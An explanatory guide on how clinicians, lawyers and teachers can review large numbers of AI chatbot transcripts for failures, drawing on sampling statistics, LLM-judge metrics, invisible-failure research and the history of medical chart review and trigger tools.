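# How clinicians, lawyers and teachers can review large volumes of AI conversations for failures

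## What does it mean to review an AI system through its conversations?

A hospital, law firm or school that offers people a chatbot usually keeps a record of its conversations with them. Reviewing the system through its conversations means reading these records, called transcripts, and judging whether the system did its job. In testing before release, developers put prepared questions to the system and mark the answers, whereas transcripts show what real people asked, in their own words and with their own misunderstandings. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, an assistant that lets Stanford clinicians ask questions about a patient's record, and acknowledges that prepared tests cannot anticipate everything users will do with it.

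These systems run on large language models (LLMs), programs trained on vast amounts of text to generate text. Their replies are fluent even when they are wrong, so spotting a failure often takes someone who knows the subject. A failure here is anything the AI system does or omits that a clinician, lawyer, teacher or other domain expert judges wrong, unsafe or contrary to the system's purpose.

### What a transcript holds

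At minimum, a transcript contains a user's messages and the AI's replies, in order. One message and its reply make a turn. Many records contain much more. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, also lists the instructions given to the model, its intermediate reasoning, its tool calls and their results, and metadata such as timestamps and error codes.

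The instructions are usually in a system prompt, a standing text that the operator gives the model before the user types anything, such as "never recommend a dose". A tool call is a request from the model to other software, such as to search a record or book an appointment. A reviewer who sees only the chat, without the system prompt or tool calls, can misjudge the assistant's replies. "You're booked for Tuesday at ten" reads the same whether the booking software confirmed the slot or returned an error. An assistant that declines to discuss doses may be unhelpful or may be following its instructions, and the reviewer has to read the system prompt to know which.

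The records a hospital keeps depend on how it built the system. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Scout, an assistant at Duke University's hospitals that searches one patient's record at a clinician's request. Scout's log links each task to one user, one patient record, one response and that response's citations. Scout carries nothing over from one task to the next, so a "conversation" with it is a single exchange. About three-quarters of ChatEHR sessions are also single exchanges.

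Even a full chat transcript contains little beyond the AI system's inputs and outputs. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard record with nine fields: a header, the model and its version, the user, the target (usually the patient concerned), the inputs, the internal artifacts such as reasoning traces, the outputs, the outcomes, and any feedback. For reviewers, the most important gap in a transcript is probably the outcomes, such as whether the patient went to the emergency department or whether anyone took the wrong dose. Noori and colleagues acknowledge that this information often arrives late or is stored in another system, so reviewers mostly have to judge what the assistant did without knowing what happened afterwards.

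User feedback fills little of that gap. ChatEHR has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but Shah and colleagues report that about 5% of users press them. A thumbs-up also records only that the user was satisfied, and a user who can't recognise a dosing error may be satisfied with an answer that contains one.

### Message, conversation, pattern

Dubois and colleagues separate three levels of review. In a single message, a reviewer can check whether a dose is correct. Across a whole conversation, the reviewer can check whether the assistant eventually sent the patient to a doctor after several vague replies, and across the population of transcripts, whether answers are worse at night, in Spanish, or since the last software update.

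A failure that is obvious across a whole conversation can be invisible in a single exchange. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) pairs chatbots with simulated users who have psychiatric vulnerabilities. It scores each exchange and each whole conversation separately, because harm can build up over many turns. For example, a single comforting reply to someone with obsessive doubts looks like ordinary kindness, but a long run of them can feed the compulsion to keep asking. The study's turn-level scores rate each exchange on its own, so they leave out how earlier turns change its meaning.

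Even an attentive reader can miss patterns across many records when reading them one at a time. The clearest example in Noori and colleagues is an alarm system in a Swiss intensive care unit, not a chatbot. The system estimated a lower risk the longer a patient had gone without a laboratory test, even for patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. Staff at the bedside had no way to see this pattern, which the researchers found by comparing records.

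The meaning of a percentage also depends on the level. ChatEHR's first twelve weeks produced 16,427 conversations containing 23,633 AI replies, so "2% contained an error" could mean 2% of the conversations or 2% of the replies.

### What experts see, and what they lack

Two defects found at Duke in spring 2026 show how the work divides between engineers and clinicians. The team that built Scout found that one of its components could fail partway through a search, which could lead the system to write an answer without evidence. Engineers can find and fix this kind of defect themselves. The other defect emerged when clinicians evaluated a task for drafting hospital discharge summaries. The model sometimes misread doses written out in prose and added them up wrongly. The result looked plausible, and according to Yeh and colleagues, only reviewers familiar with the conventions of clinical notes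 could spot the error. Before any affected output reached a patient's chart, the team changed the task to copy medication details word for word and forbade dose calculations.

The same kind of knowledge matters outside medication. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), a study of how scholars judge AI answers to research questions, one expert caught a system treating two states as compatible when anyone in the field would know they exclude each other. Experts also keep the purpose of the conversation in mind. *Should product managers and engineers collaborate on error analysis?* (2025), an entry in hamel.dev's guide for practitioners, suggests that domain experts ask "Has an appointment been made?" and leave engineers to ask whether the tool call succeeded.

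Developers can't easily supply this knowledge themselves. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) followed a university team for twelve weeks as it built a chatbot to advise instructors on teaching. The developers drafted criteria from online advice about good practice, found them generic, and brought in teaching consultants to revise them.

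Those consultants lacked time and familiarity with AI. Some struggled to remember that their job was to improve the criteria another model would use to score the chatbot, and drifted back to describing what they wanted from the chatbot itself. The team also asked experts to rate conversations, which meant reading each one in full, deciding which criteria applied, and giving and justifying a rating. This soon proved too tedious, so the developers took over. That saved time, but the developers had already said they were not experts in the field. Many clinicians, lawyers and teachers also don't program and have had little reason to learn sampling statistics, so they find it hard to search a large archive or to infer from a few hundred transcripts what the rest are like.

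### A hospital with 40,000 conversations a month

A hypothetical hospital has an AI assistant that answers patients' questions about symptoms, medicines and appointments. The assistant has 40,000 conversations a month. At five minutes each, reading them all would take about 3,300 hours, the full-time work of about twenty people. The hospital has three clinicians who can each spare four hours a week, so together they can read about 600 conversations a month, or 1.5% of the total.

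The volume is high but realistic. Scout handled 80,465 tasks in eleven months, most of them before it was open to all of Duke's doctors. Shah Lab's *ChatEHR* page reports more than 150,000 sessions by July 2026. Both systems serve hospital staff, and an assistant open to patients has more potential users.

Five minutes is a rougher guess. In the mental-health audit, doctors rated a median of 16 exchanges in a session of 22 minutes, so five minutes covers three or four exchanges at that pace. Checking a reply against a patient's notes takes longer. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians took about ten minutes to evaluate one AI-written summary of a patient's record. At ten minutes each, the three clinicians would get through 300 conversations. At either pace, they will leave at least 98% of the month's conversations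 unread, so it matters which ones they pick.

Which conversations the clinicians should read depends on what they want to know. If they want to find out what kinds of failure occur, they need a varied set and can seek out conversations likely to contain failures. Dubois and colleagues advise including conversations of different lengths and over-representing rare but serious topics, such as mental health crises. Husain and Shankar (2025) recommend a similar approach in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, a guide for teams building AI products. A domain expert writes free-form notes on at least 30 varied conversations, then reads similar ones suggested by software, and stops when further reading turns up no new kinds of failure.

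The other task is to measure the prevalence of a known failure, which is its share of all conversations. The simplest sound approach is to take a random sample, in which every conversation from the month has the same chance of selection, and to keep the definition of the failure fixed while the clinicians count. A sample of conversations picked because they looked suspicious will overstate the prevalence, often by a large margin.

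A physician at Duke read 500 randomly chosen requests to develop categories for what clinicians ask Scout to do. Yeh and colleagues state that this sample was "not used as a prevalence estimate". It was poorly suited to that purpose because the categories were still changing as the physician read. The sample was also drawn from distinct requests, so a request that clinicians had run a thousand times was no more likely to be selected than one typed once.

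### Terms for sorting and counting

Such reading produces a codebook, which is a list of named kinds of behaviour, each with a definition and examples, for labelling transcripts. Duke's codebook named kinds of request, but the invented hospital's would name kinds of failure. One entry might be "missed urgency: the patient describes a warning sign and the assistant does not advise urgent care". A rubric is a set of written criteria for rating a conversation. Croxford and colleagues used a rubric with nine criteria, including whether a summary is accurate, thorough and succinct, most of them scored from one to five.

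An LLM judge is a large language model instructed to apply a rubric or codebook to transcripts. It can process all 40,000 conversations, which no group of clinicians will do. It can be used for triage, sorting conversations so that experts read those most likely to contain failures first, or read only those. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, which concerns answers to patients' questions about medical procedures, proposes that the model screen at scale and pass uncertain or safety-sensitive cases to people.

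Suppose the hospital runs a judge over the whole month's conversations to look for missed urgency. Suppose also that somebody knows which conversations really contain it, though in practice nobody ever does. The counts might look like this.

| | Urgency missed | Urgency not missed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Judge flags it | 320 | 1,280 | 1,600 |
| Judge does not flag it | 80 | 38,320 | 38,400 |
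| Total | 400 | 39,600 | 40,000 |

- **Prevalence** is 400 out of 40,000, or 1%.
- **Recall**, also called sensitivity, is the share of real failures that the judge flags: 320 out of 400, or 80%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged conversations that really contain the failure: 320 out of 1,600, or 20%.
- **Specificity** is the share of failure-free conversations that the judge correctly leaves alone: 38,320 out of 39,600, or about 97%.

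Even with a specificity of 97%, four flags in five are false alarms. Failure-free conversations outnumber failures by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging 3% of the failure-free ones produces more flags than the failures do. There are also more flagged conversations than the clinicians can read in a month.

If the clinicians draw their 600 conversations at random from all 40,000, they should expect to find about six cases of missed urgency. That gives an unbiased estimate of 1%, but a loose one, since with so few cases the true rate could easily be half that or double. If they draw the 600 from the flagged conversations instead, they should expect about 120 cases, which is far better for learning how the assistant goes wrong. But reporting that the assistant misses urgency in 20% of all conversations would overstate the rate by a factor of twenty. The clinicians would also never see the 80 failures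 that the judge missed, however many flagged conversations they read. To learn that those failures exist, someone has to read unflagged conversations.

In a real hospital, the columns of the table would come from the clinicians' own labels, which are the reference standard for checking the judge. Clinicians do not always give the same item the same label. Inter-rater agreement is how often reviewers' ratings of the same item match, often corrected for the agreement expected by chance.

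## Which failures can be seen in a transcript?

A reviewer can identify a failure only if the transcript contains evidence of it. When the user complains about a wrong answer, the failure is easy to spot. If the user says nothing, as many do, the reviewer has to recognise the error without help. Other failures can't be identified from the transcript because they depend on a fact it doesn't include, such as a patient's allergy.

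### Failures without a complaint

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, measured how often users give no sign that a conversation has failed. They had language models label 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The models tagged 62,557 as failures. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. In 12% the user did, for instance by correcting the assistant, and the other 9% were a mixture. A team that looked only for complaints would miss about four in five failed conversations.

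Some failures draw no complaint because the user asks one question and leaves. In the paper's first version, which used a larger WildChat sample, 63.5% of the conversations had only one user message. The share of failures without a complaint was 78% overall but 54.7% in longer conversations. A hospital whose patients usually send several messages may find a share closer to 54.7%, which would still mean that more than half of its failures draw no complaint.

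Potts and Sudhof sort the invisible failures into eight patterns, which they call archetypes. The table lists seven of them, with hypothetical examples from a hospital assistant. The eighth covers failures that fit none of these.

| Archetype | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence trap | The assistant states something false with certainty, and the user accepts it | It tells a patient that two medicines are safe together when they are not |
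| Silent mismatch | It gives a plausible answer to a different question | A patient asks how to stop a medicine and gets instructions for taking it |
| Drift | The conversation loses the user's goal | A question about one rash turns into general advice on skin care |
| Death spiral | The assistant repeats itself despite corrections | A patient reports a broken booking link and gets the same link three more times |
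| Contradiction unravel | It reverses an earlier statement without acknowledging the change | It advises taking a tablet with food, then on an empty stomach |
| Walkaway | The user leaves with the goal unmet and no complaint | A patient asks which clinic is open today, gets a list of all clinics, and stops writing |
| Partial recovery | Someone catches an error, but the correction is incomplete | The assistant corrects the name of a drug but keeps the wrong dose |

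Any careful reader can spot a death spiral or a contradiction. In one WildChat conversation, the assistant said Baltimore had the most gun murders of any US city in 2019, then gave figures of 348 homicides for Baltimore and 492 for Chicago. The user never objected. A confidence trap is harder to spot because the reviewer has to know the right answer. Confidence traps and drift were the two most common archetypes in the paper's first version. A silent mismatch is visible only to someone who can work out what the user wanted. Identifying a walkaway is partly guesswork, since a patient who stops writing may have got what they needed.

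Whether a failure is visible in a transcript also depends on the user. In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) applied the same labelling method to WildChat conversations up to July 2025 and had another model grade each user's skill with AI. About 86% of failures were invisible among the least skilled users, compared with 22% among the most skilled. Some of that gap comes from the grading itself, because the model graded users as skilled partly for questioning and correcting the assistant, which also makes failures visible. Even so, a hospital that picks conversations to review based on complaints will probably read too many from confident users and too few from patients who accept whatever they are told.

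### Testing the labels

The labelling had two stages. First, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) each listed signals in a conversation turn by turn, such as a user repeating a request or the assistant contradicting itself. Claude Opus 4.6 then read the report of these signals and judged whether and how the conversation had failed.

Potts and Sudhof measured how well models agreed on the verdicts using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.84 when the models judged from the same signal reports and 0.62 when they judged from the raw transcripts. The difference is unsurprising, because models that read the same report have little room to disagree about what happened in the conversation. If the first stage missed a wrong dose, every model that reads the report will miss it too, and they will all agree. The 0.84 therefore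 shows how consistent the second stage is, but not whether its verdicts are right.

Models can also agree on a wrong answer when each reads the transcript independently. In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) used three models to label why a pupil had gone wrong in each of 100 excerpts from online mathematics lessons taught by human tutors. Agreement between the models, measured by kappa, was 0.76 to 0.78, but agreement between each model and the labels agreed by two researchers was only 0.52 to 0.60. The models all tended to label other kinds of mistake as conceptual misunderstandings. The human labels were somewhat unreliable too, since kappa between the two researchers was only 0.59 before they discussed their disagreements. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern in multiple-choice tests. When two models both got a question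 wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer, and more accurate models did so more often.

The human checks on the WildChat labels were limited. For the paper's first version, the two researchers each read 100 transcripts alongside a model's analysis and judged the labels to be high quality. They could see the labels as they read, which makes it easy to agree with them, and the conversations covered 59 subject areas, far more than two people can know well. In one conversation, a user asked whether a new employee in Stockholm would be entitled to parental leave, and ChatGPT answered that they generally would. Claude Opus marked this as an error because the answer left out a minimum period of employment. Checking whether Opus was right requires knowledge of Swedish employment law.

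The failure rate depended heavily on the method. The first version used a single model, with instructions to leave out doubtful cases, and found that the assistant had failed to do what the user asked in 18% of about 169,000 WildChat conversations. The later method gave a rate of 63% on conversations from the same collection. Neither rate is a sound estimate of how often a hospital's assistant fails, but the share of failures without a complaint barely changed between the two methods.

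ChatGPT and its competitors have also improved since 2024. For the first version, Claude Opus examined about a thousand failed conversations and predicted that 94% of the failures would persist with a more capable model. In a more direct test for the current version, newer models answered 2,000 of the single-message prompts. The failure rate was 41.7% for the original answers and under 10% for the new ones, so the prediction looks badly wrong, at least for single questions.

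Some of that fall may come from the judge. Potts and Sudhof note that their labelling model was much more capable than the GPT-4 model whose answers it was marking, and that anyone monitoring the newest models lacks this advantage. A judge is less likely to catch a mistake it would make itself. There were also no users to react to the new answers, so the test doesn't measure whether people now complain more. Even at a 5% failure rate, the hypothetical hospital would have about 2,000 failures to find among its 40,000 conversations each month.

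### What only the user knows

In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) collected information that users have about a conversation but never type into it. Their browser extension lets people submit a ChatGPT conversation with its purpose, a note on how it went and a rating from one to five. In a two-week pilot, 25 college students contributed 194 usable conversations. The average rating was 4.19, but 45 of the conversations (23%) had failed according to the students' own notes and ratings.

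A reviewer who read only the conversations rated one or two would have missed at least 33 of the 45 failures, because only 12 conversations had ratings that low. One student sent 16 follow-up messages, rated the conversation a four, and noted that the answers were wrong about 10% of the time. According to Ojewale and colleagues, nothing in that transcript marked the conversation as a failure.

The researchers conclude that most of the failures could be recognized only by reading the student's note alongside the transcript. Their method partly guarantees this result, because the two coders read the notes before the transcripts and counted a conversation as a failure only if the note or rating showed that the student's goal was unmet. A fair test would have a second group of coders read the transcripts without the notes and see how many of the 45 failures they could find. The students also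 chose which conversations to submit, so 23% is not the failure rate for everything they asked ChatGPT.

Conversation length is visible in a transcript, and it was linked to failure. Conversations with at least one follow-up message failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% for single exchanges. Reviewers could use length to choose what to read, although a long conversation may simply be about a hard task.

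Users' notes don't reveal errors that the user believed. The students reported factual errors in only seven conversations, which Ojewale and colleagues treat as a minimum. Notes are best at revealing a silent mismatch, because the user knows what they wanted, but an expert is needed to spot the confidence trap. A hospital could catch some failures of both kinds by asking a random sample of patients what they needed and whether they got it, then giving the clinicians the replies along with the transcripts.

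### What to attach to a transcript

Of the information missing from a transcript, the operator's instructions are the easiest to supply, because one system prompt covers many conversations. The reviewer needs the version in use on the day of the conversation. In education, the instructions may come from a teacher, and the EduWild dataset pairs conversations with teachers' instructions.

A patient's history matters more and is harder to attach to a transcript. Sayres, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI*, had Google's Gemini answer health questions with and without access to a matching patient record. Clinicians then rated a subset of the answers, always with the full record in front of them. On a scale from −1 to 1, their average helpfulness rating was 0.13 for answers written without the record and 0.53 for answers written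 with a short summary of the patient's conditions and medicines. In the answers written without the record, the clinicians noticed missed warning signs, such as a history of sleep apnoea or blood loss that called for immediate care. One question was about what a fast heart rate means. A general explanation would serve many people, but this patient's record showed a persistently fast heart rate along with weight loss and chronic fatigue.

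The study did not test how clinicians would have rated the same answers without the record, but they would probably not have noticed that an answer ignored a history they had never seen. Their ratings for safety and accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so the record mainly changed how useful the answers looked. Reviewers also need the record to spot failures in routine requests. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that deal with patients, gives its evaluators the patient's record. The agents often completed the immediate request without checking it against the patient's medicines or other conditions, and the task would look correctly done to a reviewer who had only the chat.

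Judging a reply against the patient's record can be unfair, because the assistant may never have had the record. It seems best for reviewers to first decide whether the reply was reasonable given what the assistant could see, then open the record and decide whether the reply was right for this patient. If it was reasonable but wrong for the patient, that suggests the hospital set up the assistant badly or the assistant should have asked a question that it didn't.

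Lawyers face the same difficulty with the facts of a case. A firm can attach the client's file, but an advice service open to the public usually has no file, and the user may have left out the fact that decides the matter. Reviewers can still check whether the assistant asked for it, because a failure to ask is fully visible in the transcript. Such failures seem to be common. In the first version of their study, Potts and Sudhof report that in 79% of failures the model answered when it should have asked for clarification or missing details, though that figure too is based on Claude Opus's judgement.

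The outcome of a conversation is the hardest information to add to a transcript, because it may not be known until weeks later, if ever. A hospital can match conversations to later admissions, but a match alone is weak evidence of bad advice, since some patients get worse after good advice.

Sometimes nobody can supply the information missing from a transcript. The tutoring transcripts lacked the pupils' written work, the shared screen and the tone of voice. The researchers decided that 21 of the 100 excerpts contained too little information for a diagnosis, while the models classified only 9 or 10 that way. In one excerpt, the recording cut out halfway through a pupil's division, and all three models still diagnosed a conceptual misunderstanding. Reviewers, human or AI, need a "cannot tell" label and encouragement to use it.

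### Who may read the transcripts

A transcript is most informative with the chart or case file attached, but that version is also the most sensitive. In the United States, the HIPAA Privacy Rule lets a hospital use identifiable records for its own quality assessment without asking each patient, provided it uses only the minimum necessary information. The hospital's own clinicians can therefore often read a conversation alongside the chart. Outside reviewers more often work from a de-identified copy.

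The rule allows two ways to de-identify data. One is to remove 18 types of identifier, including names, most details of place below the level of a state, and every part of a date except the year. The other is to have an expert determine that the risk of identifying anyone is very small.

Removing dates can remove the evidence of a failure. Sayres and colleagues found that errors about time were the largest group of errors in Gemini's use of patient records. In one case, a user asked about a laboratory culture taken in November, and Gemini treated an abscess and a course of antibiotics from August as the immediate reason for it. If only the year remained, that answer would look sensible. Replacing each date with the number of days since the first one would keep the gap visible. HIPAA also permits a "limited data set", which leaves out names but keeps dates and towns, for research or quality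 work under a signed agreement. Places can matter as much as dates, since a lawyer would not know which country's law to apply if "Stockholm" were deleted from the question about parental leave.

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act, the main US law on student records, lets a school share them without consent with school officials who have a legitimate educational interest. A pupil's own teacher would normally qualify, but a panel of teachers from other schools would usually need consent or de-identified copies. Cohn and colleagues worked from de-identified transcripts under their university's ethics rules. Audio would have included the tone of voice missing from those transcripts, but a child's voice can identify the child.

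Legal privilege, which keeps communications between lawyer and client out of court, is less settled for AI conversations. *What You Tell Your AI Could End Up In Court* (Arshad, 2026) describes how a New York federal court ordered Bradley Heppner, who was facing securities fraud charges, to hand over defence notes he had drafted with Claude. The order was made in February 2026. *התייעצתם עם AI לפני שפניתם לעו"ד. תצטרכו לחשוף את השיחה?* (Gil, 2026), an article in the Israeli newspaper Globes, reports that a Texas court later held that privilege did cover a party's use of ChatGPT in a commercial dispute. Both cases concern people who consulted a chatbot themselves, so they do not settle the position of a law firm that reviews its own assistant. But showing privileged material to outsiders can forfeit the privilege, so a firm has a strong reason to keep such reviews among its own lawyers.

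These limits also affect the research. Ojewale and colleagues told students not to submit sensitive or private conversations, so their collection probably has few of the medical and personal exchanges that clinicians would most want to check. Software that groups conversations can report some patterns without showing anyone the text, but someone with permission to read a particular answer still has to judge whether it was safe.

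## What can be learned from the review of medical charts?

Hospitals had more records than anyone could read long before they had chatbots. A patient's chart contains notes, orders, test results and a list of the medicines given during a stay. Some charts contain signs that the treatment injured the patient, and it usually takes a doctor to tell such an injury apart from the illness. Since the 1970s, researchers have looked for ways to have doctors read only the charts most likely to show such an injury.

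### Two-stage review

The best-known review of medical charts is the Harvard Medical Practice Study. In *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients*, Brennan, Leape and colleagues (1991) estimated how often hospital care injured patients in New York State in 1984. They counted an injury as an adverse event if medical care, rather than the patient's disease, caused it and if it lengthened the stay or left the patient disabled on discharge. They drew a random sample of 31,429 charts from 51 hospitals and managed to screen 30,195 of them.

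In the first stage, trained nurses and medical-records analysts checked each chart against a fixed list of criteria, without having to decide whether anyone had done anything wrong. *Direct medical costs of adverse events in Dutch hospitals*, a later study of the same kind, used 18 criteria, including an unplanned return to the operating room, a cardiac arrest and a documented complaint about care. The last criterion was any other undesirable outcome, so screeners could flag a worrying chart that met none of the others. The New York screeners flagged 7,817 charts, about a quarter of the total.

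In the second stage, two physicians independently read each flagged chart, except for a few that were unavailable. They rated how confident they were that medical care had caused an injury, on a scale up to six, and an average of four or more counted as an adverse event. They also judged whether the care was negligent, meaning below the standard expected of physicians in their community. A supervising physician settled disagreements about whether an adverse event had occurred. The physicians found 1,278 adverse events, about one for every six charts they read. From the events discovered during the 1984 stays, Brennan and colleagues estimated that 3.7% of admissions involved an adverse event.

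The first stage meant that physicians didn't have to review 22,378 charts, but it risked missing injuries in them. To check the screening, a supervisor rescreened 1% of all charts on a blank form. If the supervisor's answers are taken as correct, the original screening had a sensitivity of 89%. This measures how well the screeners applied the list of criteria, not what share of all injuries they caught, because the supervisor would also have missed any injury that met none of the criteria.

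*The Harvard medical practice study trigger system performance in deceased patients* reports a more demanding check. In 20 charts, a second screening found criteria that the first had missed, and five of those charts contained an adverse event. Reviewers also examined charts in which neither screening had found anything and discovered two more events. The estimated recall was 92%. Most of the missed events were in charts where the first screener had overlooked a criterion, so better screening would have helped more than a longer list of criteria.

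### Trigger tools

Two-stage review takes a lot of work, and hospitals wanted a method they could repeat every month. Many now use triggers, which are easily spotted clues that a patient may have come to harm. For example, naloxone reverses the effects of opioids, so finding it among a patient's medicines could mean that staff gave too much morphine, though the patient may instead have arrived after an overdose at home.

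The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), a non-profit organisation in Massachusetts, assembled 53 triggers into its Global Trigger Tool. Griffin and Resar (2009), in *IHI Global Trigger Tool for Measuring Adverse Events*, give the procedure:

1. Every two weeks, the hospital draws ten charts at random from adults who left at least 30 days earlier, so that any readmission will show.
2. Two reviewers, usually nurses, separately search each chart for triggers. They don't read it from front to back, and they stop after 20 minutes.
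3. When they find a trigger, they read the notes around it. A blood test showing very slow clotting, for instance, sends them to look for bleeding. If they find no harm, they move on.
4. They grade each harm from temporary injury to death, then compare their findings and agree on a summary.
5. A physician questions them about the summary and makes the final decision, usually without reading the charts.

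The time limit exists because early testers tended to choose thin charts, which made the sample no longer random. Transcript reviewers would be similarly tempted to choose short conversations. Skipping the long ones could make an assistant look better than it is, since longer conversations failed more often in the student pilot by Ojewale and colleagues.

Griffin and Resar let hospitals change their triggers without restarting their statistics, because the hospitals count harms, not triggers. But the old and new harm rates are comparable only if reviewers find about the same share of harms with the new list as with the old one. If a hospital adds a very good trigger, its measured harm rate may rise even though patients are harmed no more often than before.

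*'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared the Global Trigger Tool with two cheaper methods on the same 795 admissions to three US hospitals: voluntary reporting by staff, and the Patient Safety Indicators, a program that searches the codes hospitals assign to each stay. At one hospital, a physician-led team also reviewed all the available information on each patient, which gave a reference standard for measuring recall and specificity.

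| Method | Adverse events found, of 393 | Recall at one hospital | Specificity at one hospital |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Global Trigger Tool | 354 | 94.9% | 100% |
| Patient Safety Indicators | 35 | 5.8% | 98.5% |
| Voluntary reporting | 4 | 0% | 100% |

All the researchers had ties to IHI, which partly funded the work, and even the fullest review could find only what staff had documented. But the gap is far too wide for either limitation to explain. The hospitals also had well-established safety programmes, so careless management probably doesn't explain why there were only four reports. Voluntary reporting, like an assistant's thumbs-down button, depends on someone noticing a problem and taking the trouble to report it.

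Classen and colleagues found an adverse event in 33.2% of admissions, about nine times the Harvard figure. Much of the difference probably comes from their broader definition, which included temporary harm that needed treatment even if it did not lengthen the stay. Of their 393 events, 227 fell into this mildest category. Patients in US hospitals had also become sicker since 1984. Before comparing the failure rates of two chatbots, it helps to check that both reviews counted the same things.

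### How often a trigger is right

*Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients* (Gutiérrez-Mendoza, Manias and Nicholson, 2025) reviewed 100 studies and found that 66 gave no figures for how well the triggers predicted harm. Among the other 34, average precision was 54.5% for the IHI tool and 43.9% for the Harvard criteria. The precision of individual triggers ranged from 0% to 100%.

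*Adverse events in the neonatal intensive care unit identified by triggers* (2025) helps explain that range. Hospital-acquired infection had a precision of 100% as a trigger because the infection was itself a harm. High blood sugar appeared in 38% of charts and pointed to harm in 59% of those. Phenobarbital, a sedative, never pointed to harm, though it appeared in only about seven charts. Naloxone did not appear at all. A trigger that works in one hospital may be useless on a particular ward, so reviewers need to test their list and drop the triggers that waste their time.

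Precision does not measure the harms that triggers miss. *Active monitoring of antifungal adverse events in hospitalized patients* (2024) covered 480 patients, of whom 316 had a trigger and 138 of those had an adverse drug event. The researchers could report a recall of 97% because they also read the other 164 charts, where they found four more events.

Hospitals with electronic records can use software to search for triggers. Marks, Gibney and colleagues (2026), in *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED Using eTriggers*, tested two such triggers in the emergency departments of nine hospitals. The first found patients who went home and returned for admission within 72 hours. Physicians judged that 11.0% of these cases involved a missed chance to make a correct or timely diagnosis, so the trigger's precision was 11.0%. The second found patients who moved from an ordinary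 ward to intensive care within 24 hours, and its precision was 18.6%. At a median of five minutes per chart, a physician would need about 45 minutes to find each missed diagnosis with the first trigger and 27 minutes with the second. Zimolzak, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning to Enhance Electronic Detection of Diagnostic Errors*, describe low precision as a general problem with electronic triggers.

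### Overall judgement and fixed criteria

In implicit review, an expert reads a chart and judges the care as a whole. In explicit review, the reviewer checks the chart against fixed, written criteria. The Harvard study used explicit review to select charts and relied mainly on implicit review to judge them.

The study's physicians agreed fairly well about adverse events but poorly about negligence. A second team reviewed 318 flagged charts at two hospitals. The two teams agreed about adverse events in 89% of charts, with a kappa of 0.61. They agreed about negligence in 93%, but with a kappa of only 0.24. The percentage was high because in most charts neither team found negligence. Of the 25 charts in which at least one team found it, both teams found it in only four.

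Explicit criteria generally improve agreement, but some still require judgement. In the study of deceased patients, two screenings with the same criteria agreed 90% of the time, yet the average kappa was 0.42. Kappa was 0.75 for an unplanned transfer to intensive care, which is recorded, and slightly below zero for an adverse drug reaction, which someone has to recognise. *Measuring hospital adverse events*, a study of 1,138 inpatients, also found that nurses seemed to agree more on objective triggers that were consistently recorded in particular parts of the chart.

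The wording of a question can change the answer as much as the choice of reviewer. The US Institute of Medicine had estimated that medical errors caused up to 98,000 deaths a year. *How many deaths are due to medical error?* criticised the methods behind that figure as highly subjective, and noted that the original studies had not formally tested how reliably reviewers judged preventability. Hayward and Hofer (2001) then asked physicians to review 111 deaths at seven hospitals for US veterans. According to KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes*, the physicians rated 6% of the deaths as probably or definitely preventable. Including deaths rated as possibly preventable raised the figure to 22.7%.

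According to Longwoods, a health-care publisher, Hayward and Hofer also asked reviewers to estimate the chance that each patient would have lived to discharge, or for at least three months in good cognitive health, if care had been optimal. That is a much stricter test than whether better care might have helped. Their national estimate was 5,000 to 15,000 preventable deaths a year. A critic in the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's newsletter (APSF, 2001) suspected that some reviewers wanted to show that the earlier figures were too high, but noted that 6% was close to the Harvard study's 8%. Reviewers of a chatbot would probably flag far more replies if asked whether a reply could have contributed to harm than if asked whether a better one would probably have prevented it.

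Chart reviewers are also prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to judge a decision more harshly after learning that it turned out badly. In the Harvard study, physicians attributed 22% of the mildest adverse events to negligence, and 51% of those that ended in death. Worse care may well cause worse injuries, so part of the difference could be real. The study can't separate this effect from hindsight bias, because the reviewers could see how each case ended. Marks and colleagues told their physicians to look for missed diagnoses "regardless of harm", but let them read about the later hospital stay.

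Most transcripts stop before the outcome, which protects reviewers from some of this bias. If a hospital attaches outcomes, reviewers should judge the AI's reply before looking at them.

### Language models as chart screeners

Researchers have quickly adopted language models for this work. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* (Kim, Oh and Jeong, 2026) found 83 studies on adverse drug reactions alone. The emergency-department study by Marks and colleagues is especially useful because it tested models on real charts that triggers had already selected. Two physicians from a panel of five had independently read each of the 288 cases and settled their disagreements. The researchers then gave the same cases and instructions to six models.

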